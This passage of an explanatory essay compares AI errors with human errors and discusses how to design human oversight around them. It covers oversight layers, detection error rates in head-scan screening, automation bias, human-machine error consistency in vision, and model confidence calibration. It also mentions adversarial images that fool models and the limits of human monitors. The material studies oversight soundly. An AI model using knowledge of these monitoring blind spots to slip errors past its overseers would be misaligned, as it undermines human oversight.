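# How AI Errors Differ from Human Errors, and How to Design Oversight Around Them

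## What is human oversight, and what counts as an error?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. Examples include a radiologist checking a program's reading of a brain scan, a safety driver in a self-driving car, and a programmer watching a coding agent (a language model that carries out a long task step by step, using software tools). Lawmakers rely heavily on oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Oversight assumes that people will notice the system's errors. Whether they do depends a good deal on how much their own errors overlap with the system's, and comparing the two requires defining what counts as an error.

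*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Under its definition, an overseer must be assigned the role, so a colleague who happens to spot an odd result does not count. The overseer monitors the system's operation and output, and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting the system, passing a case up the hierarchy or sending the model back for retraining. The overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to intervene and the power to do so.

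They consider oversight successful if it makes harm rarer or milder, and they allow for different levels of ambition. The least ambitious is having a person take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Catching individual errors is more ambitious, and the most ambitious is complementarity, where person and machine together are more accurate than either alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, gives a similar definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and warns that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes.

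### Who watches, and when

Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. Their running example is the search for a haemorrhage (bleeding) on a CT scan of the head. The task layer contains everything that produces the diagnosis: the AI tool that highlights suspect regions, the emergency radiologist who reads the images, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer contains everything used to check that work, such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for drift (a slow loss of performance as patients or scanners change), and the hours the hospital sets aside for them. The layers are defined by role, so one person can work in both at once, as an emergency radiologist does when overriding the tool and reporting the problem.

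Oversight also runs at several levels. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do damage. Systemic oversight uses evidence from many cases to change the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, and in extreme cases a regulator can withdraw approval. A hospital needs more than one level because different evidence is available at each. A radiologist who dismisses one false flag can't tell from that case alone whether the same error has occurred many times that month.

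When the person acts matters as much as where they sit. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts the arrangements by cause and effect. If nothing happens until a person approves, engineers say the person is "in the loop". If the system proceeds by default and a person can interrupt it, the person is "on the loop". For example, one computer might act only if the operator agrees, while another acts unless the operator objects within ten seconds. If the operator has dozed off, the first computer waits but the second goes ahead. In a third arrangement, a reviewer reads logs after the decision has taken effect and corrects the system's future behaviour. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read records of students' chats with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers.

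Baum and Laux do not consider the gate the safest of these, because a person can click "approve" on everything without overseeing anything. They also argue that an approver is a component of the process, whereas oversight proper is always a corrective role outside it. One person may hold both roles, but loses some critical distance by doing so. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent carries it out. For example, a plan to delete old backups may be sound, but the agent may run the delete command on the wrong folder.

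The European Data Protection Supervisor holds that real-time oversight matters most because it is the last chance to act before an output takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI agents, because their actions may be harmful or irreversible and a reader of the final output will often miss their errors. That seems right for an action such as deleting a database. But later review can be better for errors that show up only as a pattern across hundreds of cases, because a real-time overseer can't see that pattern.

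### Oversight and control

Some writers define "oversight" more narrowly. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that aim to prevent failure before or while a system runs, such as programmed limits, sandboxes, or a person with a stop button. They use "oversight" for measures that either come after the fact or belong to policy and governance. These measures detect failures, repair them, or give firms a reason to avoid future ones. They call control and oversight together "supervision".

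Real-time monitoring falls between oversight and control. They call it active oversight, but a watcher who stops the machine is exercising control. This leads to their most useful claim, that oversight can prevent a failure only if there is also some means of control. For example, an alarm can't prevent a failure if nobody can act on it. Speed also limits oversight. No one can supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, so engineers have to build the limits in beforehand. After-the-fact oversight works best where somebody can undo the damage, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

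Manheim and Homewood admit that the boundary between oversight and control depends on how one defines the system. Suppose a human inspector at the end of an automated production line rejects faulty goods. If the system is the line alone, the inspector oversees it from outside. If the system includes the inspector, it has a human in the loop and a built-in control. The goods coming off the line are the same either way, though the choice of definition can change how managers run the operation. Gaube and colleagues' broader definition is more useful for studying errors because it covers both detection and intervention. The narrower one is a good reminder to ask what an overseer can actually stop.

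### Kinds of error

Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of detection. A miss is failing to flag something that is there, and a false alarm is flagging something that is not. Correctly flagging something is a hit, and correctly leaving it unflagged is a correct rejection.

Errors of omission and commission cover actions more generally. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, define commission as doing something that should not have been done, and omission as not doing something that should have been. A miss often leads to an omission, but either can occur without the other. In one of their cases, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas detected a reversing lorry and stopped for it, but then stayed where it was without sounding its horn until the lorry clipped it.

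The same error can be labeled commission or omission, depending on whether it is classified by its result or its cause. In another of Chanda and Banerjee's cases, a traffic camera in eastern China reported a driver for holding a phone when he was scratching his face. Judged by its result, this is a false alarm, and the fine is an error of commission. Chanda and Banerjee classify errors by cause, so they call it an omission, because the system failed to register that there was no phone.

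The camera's mistake was also a perceptual error, a mistake about what is present in the input. An evaluative error is a mistake about what the perceived facts mean, how good something is, or what should be done. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which Chanda and Banerjee also discuss, made this kind of error when it consistently rated women's CVs below men's, probably because of what it had learned to treat as the mark of a good engineer. Radiologists have long made a similar distinction in their own work. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of the field, 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist missed an abnormality that was visible in retrospect. In the other 20–40%, the radiologist saw the abnormality but misjudged or misreported its significance.

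A perceptual error can be mistaken for an evaluative one. Gaube and colleagues describe a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and then scores each applicant's fit. Poor audio causes errors in the transcript, more so for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors lower the score. A hiring manager who sees only the score will take it for a judgement about the applicant, even though poor audio lowered it.

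The interview system's errors are also systematic, meaning they recur in the same kind of case and skew in the same direction, while random errors follow no such pattern. An overseer who sees one case at a time can correct either kind but can hardly tell them apart, so Gaube and colleagues assign the job of distinguishing them to reviewers at the systemic level.

### One thousand head scans

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 head CT scans through a detector, and 50 of them show a haemorrhage. The detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the scans with a haemorrhage, and 90% specificity, meaning it leaves 90% of the other scans unflagged.

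| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 45 hits | 5 misses | 50 |
| No haemorrhage | 95 false alarms | 855 correct rejections | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector is right on 45 + 855 = 900 of the 1,000 scans, an accuracy of 90%. Flagging no scans at all would raise accuracy to 95%, but all 50 patients with a bleed would go undetected. A detector with 10 hits, 40 misses, 60 false alarms and 890 correct rejections would also be 90% accurate, but no emergency department would want it.

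Accuracy is misleading here because it counts every error as equally bad. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time or leads to unnecessary treatment, but a miss can be fatal. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the detector's 5 misses and 95 false alarms do 5k + 95 units of harm, while flagging nothing does 50k. The detector is therefore worth having if k is above 95/45, or about 2.1, and almost everyone would set k higher than that for a brain haemorrhage.

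Most flags are still wrong because clean scans are so common. Only 45 of the 140 flagged scans (32%) show a bleed. If half of the 1,000 scans had bleeds, about 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

These figures are realistic, though the specificity is slightly low. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 studies and found 94.5% sensitivity and 95.3% specificity. For tools with US regulatory approval, the figures were 90.7% and 95.8%. Tools can perform much worse at individual hospitals. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool on 844 consecutive emergency scans at a Danish hospital, 63 of which showed a bleed. The tool produced 55 hits, 8 misses, 203 false alarms and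 578 correct rejections. The scans date from 2021 and the vendor has since replaced that version, so these numbers are no guide to current products. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans did better on both types of error, with 3 misses and 72 false alarms. The tool's accuracy was 75% and the resident's was 91%, but never flagging anything would have scored 92.5% despite missing all 63 bleeds.

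About three quarters of the Danish false alarms came from a few recognisable sources: thickening of the membrane around the brain, calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, and traces of surgery or tumours. A systemic review can find this kind of pattern, which a radiologist working alone on a night shift probably cannot.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, describes a detector's performance with two numbers. The first, d′, measures how well the detector tells bleeds from clean scans: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. The second, the criterion, is the amount of evidence needed to trigger a flag. The example detector has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Suppose the hospital keeps that detector but lowers the criterion until it catches 49 of the 50 bleeds. If the evidence from bleeds and clean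 scans follows two normal curves of equal width, as the theory usually assumes, the false-alarm rate rises to about 31%, or some 290 clean scans. Four more patients get a timely diagnosis, but about 195 more clean scans are flagged and accuracy falls from 90% to 71%, a trade many hospitals might accept.

### The overseer's own errors

Human oversight is also a detection task, in which the overseer looks for the machine's mistakes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes oversight this way and includes unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones among the things to detect. A hit is rejecting a wrong output, and a false alarm is rejecting a right one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this scheme to language models that audit recommendations. It adds that an overseer's accuracy can change either because the overseer has become better at telling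 right outputs from wrong ones or because the overseer has merely become more suspicious.

Accepting a wrong output is the better-known failure, and psychologists call the tendency to do so automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Skitka describes two forms. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In a simulated flight task, participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of 6 events that it failed to flag, while those without an aid missed 0.18 of the same 6. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of 6 wrong instructions, although they knew their gauges were always accurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people supervising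 a coding agent, who were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

In the head scan example, 95 of the 140 flagged scans are false alarms, so a radiologist who rechecks the flags will often find errors. Only 5 of the 860 unflagged scans, or one in 172, are missed bleeds. A hospital that has people review only the flagged scans can remove false alarms but will not catch any of the missed bleeds.

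Overturning right outputs gets less attention but deserves more, because it can create more errors than the overseer fixes. If an overseer reviews all 1,000 scans, corrects 80% of the detector's 100 wrong outputs and wrongly overturns 10% of its 900 right ones, the overseer fixes 80 errors and creates 90. If both rates hold across all kinds of case, the hospital ends up with between five and six missed bleeds instead of five, and about 105 false alarms instead of 95. This overseer would have to overturn fewer than 8.9% of the right outputs to reduce the total number of errors.

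Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that people who correct too much may suit the purpose of oversight better than people who correct too little, even if they occasionally make errors. That is defensible where wrongly accepting an output does far more harm than wrongly rejecting one. But the more accurate the machine, the more correct outputs people can wrongly change, and if 900 of every 1,000 outputs are correct, such errors could become frequent.

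## Do machines misperceive the same things as people?

An overseer can correct a machine's perceptual error only by seeing correctly what the machine misperceived. How often this happens depends on how much their errors overlap, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. Suppose a detector and a radiologist each misread 100 of the same 1,000 scans. The radiologist's own reading could correct all of the detector's errors if the two never misread the same scan, but none if they misread the same 100.

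### Measuring the overlap

Vision scientists measure this overlap with error consistency. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed it in *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2020 paper that shares only its title with the 2026 one on auditing recommendations. They borrowed Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic for agreement between raters, and applied it to whether answers were right or wrong. Two observers label the same images, and the observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Accurate observers agree a lot by luck, so the calculation also needs the agreement to expect if their errors were unrelated. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, this is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

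expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond luck, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the two observers err on exactly the same images. At 0 their errors overlap no more than luck would produce, and below 0 they overlap less than that. Here is a case in which a person and a machine are each right on 900 of 1,000 images and both wrong on 40:

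| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Machine wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is (840 + 40)/1,000 = 0.88. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0.06/0.18 = 0.33. If the errors were independent, they would coincide on only about 10 images instead of 40.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the two accuracies are equal, κ can be read as a share of copied answers. If the person copies the machine's answer on a share c of the images and answers the rest independently, the copied answers always agree and the others agree at the chance rate. Observed agreement is then c + (1 − c) × expected agreement, which makes κ equal to c. Nobody copies anything in these experiments, but a κ of 0.33 means the errors overlap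 as much as if the person had copied a third of the machine's answers. In the example, the person would copy about 33 of the machine's 100 errors and independently get about 7 of the other 67 wrong, which gives the 40 shared errors.

This interpretation of κ does not hold when the accuracies differ. Suppose the machine is right on 980 images and the person on 900, and the person's errors include all 20 of the machine's. κ is then 0.31, a little lower than before, yet the person's answers would not correct any of the machine's errors. In the table above, they would correct 60 of 100. And if either observer is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other one does. The share of the machine's errors that people also make is therefore a better measure for planning oversight, and κ is a rough guide to it.

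κ is also noisy. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for the example runs from about 0.24 to 0.43. With 100 images instead of 1,000 it would run from roughly 0.04 to 0.62, which is close to useless. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to keep accuracy near 75%, because there is little to compare when errors are rare. Few experiments with human observers have been that large.

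### From near chance to partial overlap

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared ten people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, the dominant image-recognition programs of the time. These networks identify objects by combining small local patterns. The people and the networks sorted altered photographs into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero. Even networks with different designs agreed with one another more than the people did.

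A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a smaller gap after testing 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets, but people still shared more errors with each other than with the models. On five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, the more accurate a model was, the more its errors resembled people's. Models trained on hundreds of millions of images did best on these five sets, notably CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. On the other 12 sets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. When Klein and colleagues re-analysed the data with confidence intervals, the gap between people and machines held up, but each model's interval overlapped with those of its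 neighbours in the ranking.

Those older distortions may have become too familiar to modern models, since the web is full of blurry and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six stranger ones, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. It tested 58 models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers and had 2.5 seconds with each image. The best models matched or beat the best people overall, and beat them by a wide margin when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the object. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for the older models. These low values may be partly due to arithmetic, because κ can't be high when one side is much more accurate than the other.

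In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 data, objecting that earlier work had lumped mild and severe distortions together. They scored each distortion by how far it lowered human accuracy (on a log-odds scale, in standard deviations of performance on undistorted images) and excluded those so severe that people were guessing. They then compared 31 models with people, using data from four people per condition. Convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers (a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to each other) under moderate distortion, but less like people under severe distortion. Models trained on images and text together were the most consistently human-like, though these were CLIP and BLIP, not the chat assistants people use now. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each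 other.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer, which κ does not measure. This matters for oversight because if the machine labels a blurred dog a cat, an overseer who thinks it's a bear will still object, but one who also sees a cat won't. With low-contrast images, people and models often failed on the same pictures but chose different wrong labels.

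### Silhouettes and the newest models

The best evidence on recent chat models comes from Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They showed 80 black silhouettes to 45 models, including 23 commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared the answers with those of ten people from an older experiment. The people averaged 72% and 34 of the models beat that. The average κ between two people was 0.49, and only four models reached it. A selection of the results:

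| | Accuracy | κ with the ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 71.9% | 0.49 (with one another) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 82.1% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |

Unequal accuracy doesn't explain the other models' shortfall, because two observers who are right 85% and 72% of the time can still reach a κ of about 0.62.

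I would not lean hard on the number four, though.

<br>

Five more models came within 0.03 of the line, and the test used only 80 images, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to its successors could likewise be a real effect of training or mostly noise. People also vary a lot, with κ between pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81.

Silhouettes are also a favourable test, since they were among the five kinds of image on which models were already converging with people in 2021. The people saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second, so a model that matches their errors has matched errors made at a glance, and an overseer usually has longer to look. The results were weaker on another of Athreya and Malladi's tests, which involved picking the odd one out of three objects. Over 500 trials, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people's usual choice 40%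 of the time, while always picking the object in the same position would have scored 39%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 56%.

### Where the differences come from

Older convolutional networks relied heavily on texture. When shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they tended to label it "elephant", while people labeled it "cat". Texture is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the training images but doesn't define the object. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass. Shortcuts would also explain why models make similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that two different designs trained on the same images shared more errors than one design trained on two different sets of images.

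The best commercial models name silhouettes better than people do, and silhouettes have no texture, so recent models can recognize objects without it. That doesn't show which cue they rely on when shape and texture conflict, and they probably still use other shortcuts. Li and colleagues think strong models owe some of their accuracy to background pixels. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. They blacked out a third of each picture at a time to see which part mattered most to the description. Even the newest models sometimes depended on different parts than people did. The measure is crude, with only three masks per picture, but the result also suggests that models still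 use shortcuts.

Machines also have trouble recognizing objects in unusual poses. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2025), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues made 147 images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated. They had 24 people and a dozen models choose between two labels for each image. With unlimited time, people got 98.9% of the rotated objects right. Five image-recognition networks fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones, and all five mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs. Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, varied widely: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%.

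Another network had already failed on nearly half of the rotated images, which biases the comparison against machines. On the rest, the best of the five networks still got only 82% right, while people were nearly perfect. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Gemini's score shows that a vision-language model can overcome the problem, but not whether the current Claude and GPT models have.

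Adversarial images are designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. An attacker calculates small changes to the pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, that push the model towards a wrong label. The altered picture often fools other models too, but a person still sees the original object. Engineers can harden a model by training it on such pictures, which also makes it rely more on shape. But Geirhos and colleagues found that hardened models coped worse with ordinary distortions, and that turning the picture by 90 degrees produced a 50% drop in accuracy. Neither Athreya and Malladi nor Murlidaran and Eckstein tested recent models on adversarial images, so their results can't show how much of this weakness remains.

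Models can also fail at binding, which means keeping each feature attached to the right object, so that a red car beside a blue van doesn't turn into a blue car. People make this mistake too when they see a crowded picture only briefly. Separating overlapping shapes is a closely related skill, and the vision-language models of 2024 were bad at it. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 51 tests from clinics and psychology laboratories, with 1,586 images. Clinicians consider a patient impaired if they score more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude were impaired on 18 of the 50 tests for which the comparison was possible, and Gemini on 16. All three recognised ordinary objects at least as well as people do, but they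 struggled to compare the lengths of lines, match unfamiliar blobs or separate overlapping figures.

Katherine Storrs, the study's senior author, says in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* that this pattern is "incredibly rare" in people. She suggests that AI systems show it because their training captions name plenty of objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. An overseer who watches a system identify an obscure object may wrongly assume that it can also tell which of two lines is longer, because a person who could do the first could also do the second.

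Some of this has improved since. Murlidaran and Eckstein found that missed, misnamed and invented objects had almost disappeared from the newest models' one-sentence descriptions of film stills, which were about as good as the best human ones. This is good evidence that current models bind features well enough for everyday scenes. But describing a scene in one sentence rarely requires comparing two lines or untangling overlapping outlines, so the result is only weak evidence of whether current models have the simpler skills that the 2024 models lacked.

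### How people misperceive

People's perceptual errors depend much more on viewing conditions. When Ollikka and colleagues showed the rotated objects for 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 88.4%, and at 40 milliseconds it fell to 69.8%, about as low as the networks'. Even then, people and networks mostly failed on different images. People who saw the objects briefly tended to confuse those with similar outlines, such as a jellyfish and a lampshade, while the networks could use the jellyfish's markings to identify it. The networks failed when a detail was misleading and only the overall structure identified the object.

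Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann note that fatigue may also lead people to make more errors towards the end of an experiment, and recommend showing the images to each person in a different order. Otherwise everyone would be tired for the same images, and their errors would coincide for a reason unrelated to how they see. Models don't have this problem because they process the thousandth image the same way as the first.

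People also miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage, when targets are rare, partly because they come to expect nothing and stop looking sooner. A detector with a fixed threshold applies the same threshold however rare the targets are. The errors that oversight most needs to catch are often rare by design, which makes them hard for people to find. In the previous section's head scan example, only one unflagged scan in 172 contained a missed bleed.

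### Is machine vision becoming human-like?

Machine vision has become much more accurate, and in some respects its errors have become more human. On silhouettes and sketches, the best models' errors are no longer near zero in their consistency with human errors, as they were in 2020, and training on very large collections of captioned images seems to have helped. But newer and better models have not become steadily more human-like. Of the 34 models that beat people on silhouettes, 30 fell short of human consistency. The model that came closest to people on silhouettes did little better than chance at predicting which item people would choose as the odd one out. On unfamiliar distortions, accuracy rose past the human level but consistency did not change.

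So the claim is true of some models on some tasks. A hospital can't infer from a model's score on silhouettes, or from its general reputation, whether the model will misread the same scans as the radiologists. The hospital would have to test both on its own scans, with the radiologists reading unaided and taking their usual time.

A high κ may not be good for the hospital. Suppose a person and a machine are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the person would correctly read 90 of every 100 pictures the machine gets wrong. At a κ of 0.33 that falls to 60, and at 0.59, the highest value on the silhouettes, to about 37. These are upper limits on what an overseer could catch, because someone who has seen the machine's answer may go along with it. The more closely the machine's errors match a person's, the less a human check of the same picture adds, unless the overseer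 has more time or knows something that isn't in the picture. A later section discusses this problem, called error correlation, for any pair of checkers.

On the other side, Xu and colleagues argue that models are more predictable and easier to trust when they make the same mistakes as people. This argument has some merit, because a radiologist knows that a blurred scan is hard to read and will double-check the machine's answer. People have no such instinct about pictures that look easy. Anyone who sees the stretcher labelled "matchstick" will correct it at once, but a reviewer who checks only the pictures that look difficult won't open that one.

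## How do machine judgements go wrong differently from human ones?

Reviewers who check only the cases that look difficult assume that mistakes happen where people find things hard. That assumption works fairly well for human judgement. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people tend to go wrong at the edge of what they know, and that their mistakes cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. Language models, they argue, make mistakes scattered across topics and state them as confidently as truths. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats. If this is right, a reviewer can't use the topic or tone of an answer to decide what to check.

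### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct.

Most of the excess confidence came from hard questions. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They had to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Life tables provided the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, the models were underconfident, with average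 confidence of 80.5% and a true chance of 92%.

People show much the same pattern as machines, and psychologists have known about it since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it doesn't fall far enough when accuracy drops.

Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all questions. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and says "25%" every time averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute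 per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. One volunteer is a weak baseline, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, but the best models' stated confidence is clearly some guide to when they might be wrong. On questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, models tended to state 25%, which amounts to the "I don't know" that Schneier and Sanders found missing.

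Models have more trouble judging fabricated content. Michael and colleagues asked models how likely each answer in a set was to be correct, when half the answers had been deliberately made up. The models were overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that invite fabrication, such as asking for the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, too cautious.

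Recent models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, with nearly all its answers in the 90–100% confidence band. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

Even perfect calibration may not help a reviewer choose what to check. A model that is right on 80% of questions and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures in 15 models released up to mid-2026. Calibration had improved noticeably. The second ability had improved on customer-service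 tasks but not on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks, where some of the latest models were worse at it than their predecessors.

A model's forecasts of its own success on open mathematical conjectures can be at least weakly informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and forecast its success on each. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it didn't, the settled one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

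Part of the problem may be how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the confidence the models stated depended on a separate, almost unrelated signal. Schneier and Sanders's claim about confidence no longer holds for the best-calibrated models on short questions, though it still describes some leading models fairly well.

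### Are the mistakes scattered?

Models' mistakes cluster, though often not on the questions a person would expect. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) found that models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer, and that different models took longer over the same questions. But people's difficulty labels for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, were a poor guide to how long models would reason. Models took about as long on questions in each of the three hardest categories.

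As with vision, a model that does well at one task won't necessarily do well at a closely related one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ranked 21 models by how well they graded other models' answers. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth when the standard was human preference and twentieth when it was objective correctness.

Wording is another source of apparent randomness. Rabanser and colleagues rephrased each task five ways without changing its meaning, and many models succeeded less often on the new versions. Yet most of those models coped well with real technical faults, such as a tool that timed out. The latest models were modestly better at handling paraphrases. Schneier and Sanders concede that people are sensitive to wording too, as polls show. But a poll's wording shifts opinions that may not have been firm to begin with, whereas a clerk who can process "cancel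 my subscription" can also process "end my plan".

### The same mistake or a different one each time

Suppose an essay deserves 70 marks out of 100, and three graders each mark it five times, with no memory of the earlier marks.

| Grader | Marks | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | 60 | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| B | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
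| C | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 | 65 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

Bias is the gap between a grader's average mark and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the marks from the grader's own average. The two add up to the total error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Grader A makes the same mistake every time, B makes a different one each time, and C does some of both. Averaging five independent marks divides the variance by five but doesn't change the bias, so B's expected error falls from 50 to 10 and C's from 75 to 35, while A's falls only from 102 to 100.4. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways, since machines don't get annoyed. This is good advice for B, but with A it would only make a reviewer more confident in the wrong mark.

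Hägele and colleagues applied this split to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were frontier models in mid-2025. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU, these came from ten random sets of worked examples, with three answers for each set. For SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, they ran each agent 30 times on 500 tasks and recorded which of the programmers' tests its code passed. They then calculated the share of the error that came from variance, which is 2% for grader A, 100% for B and 67% for C. (For the multiple-choice questions they used a logarithmic measure of error, and squared error gave similar results.)

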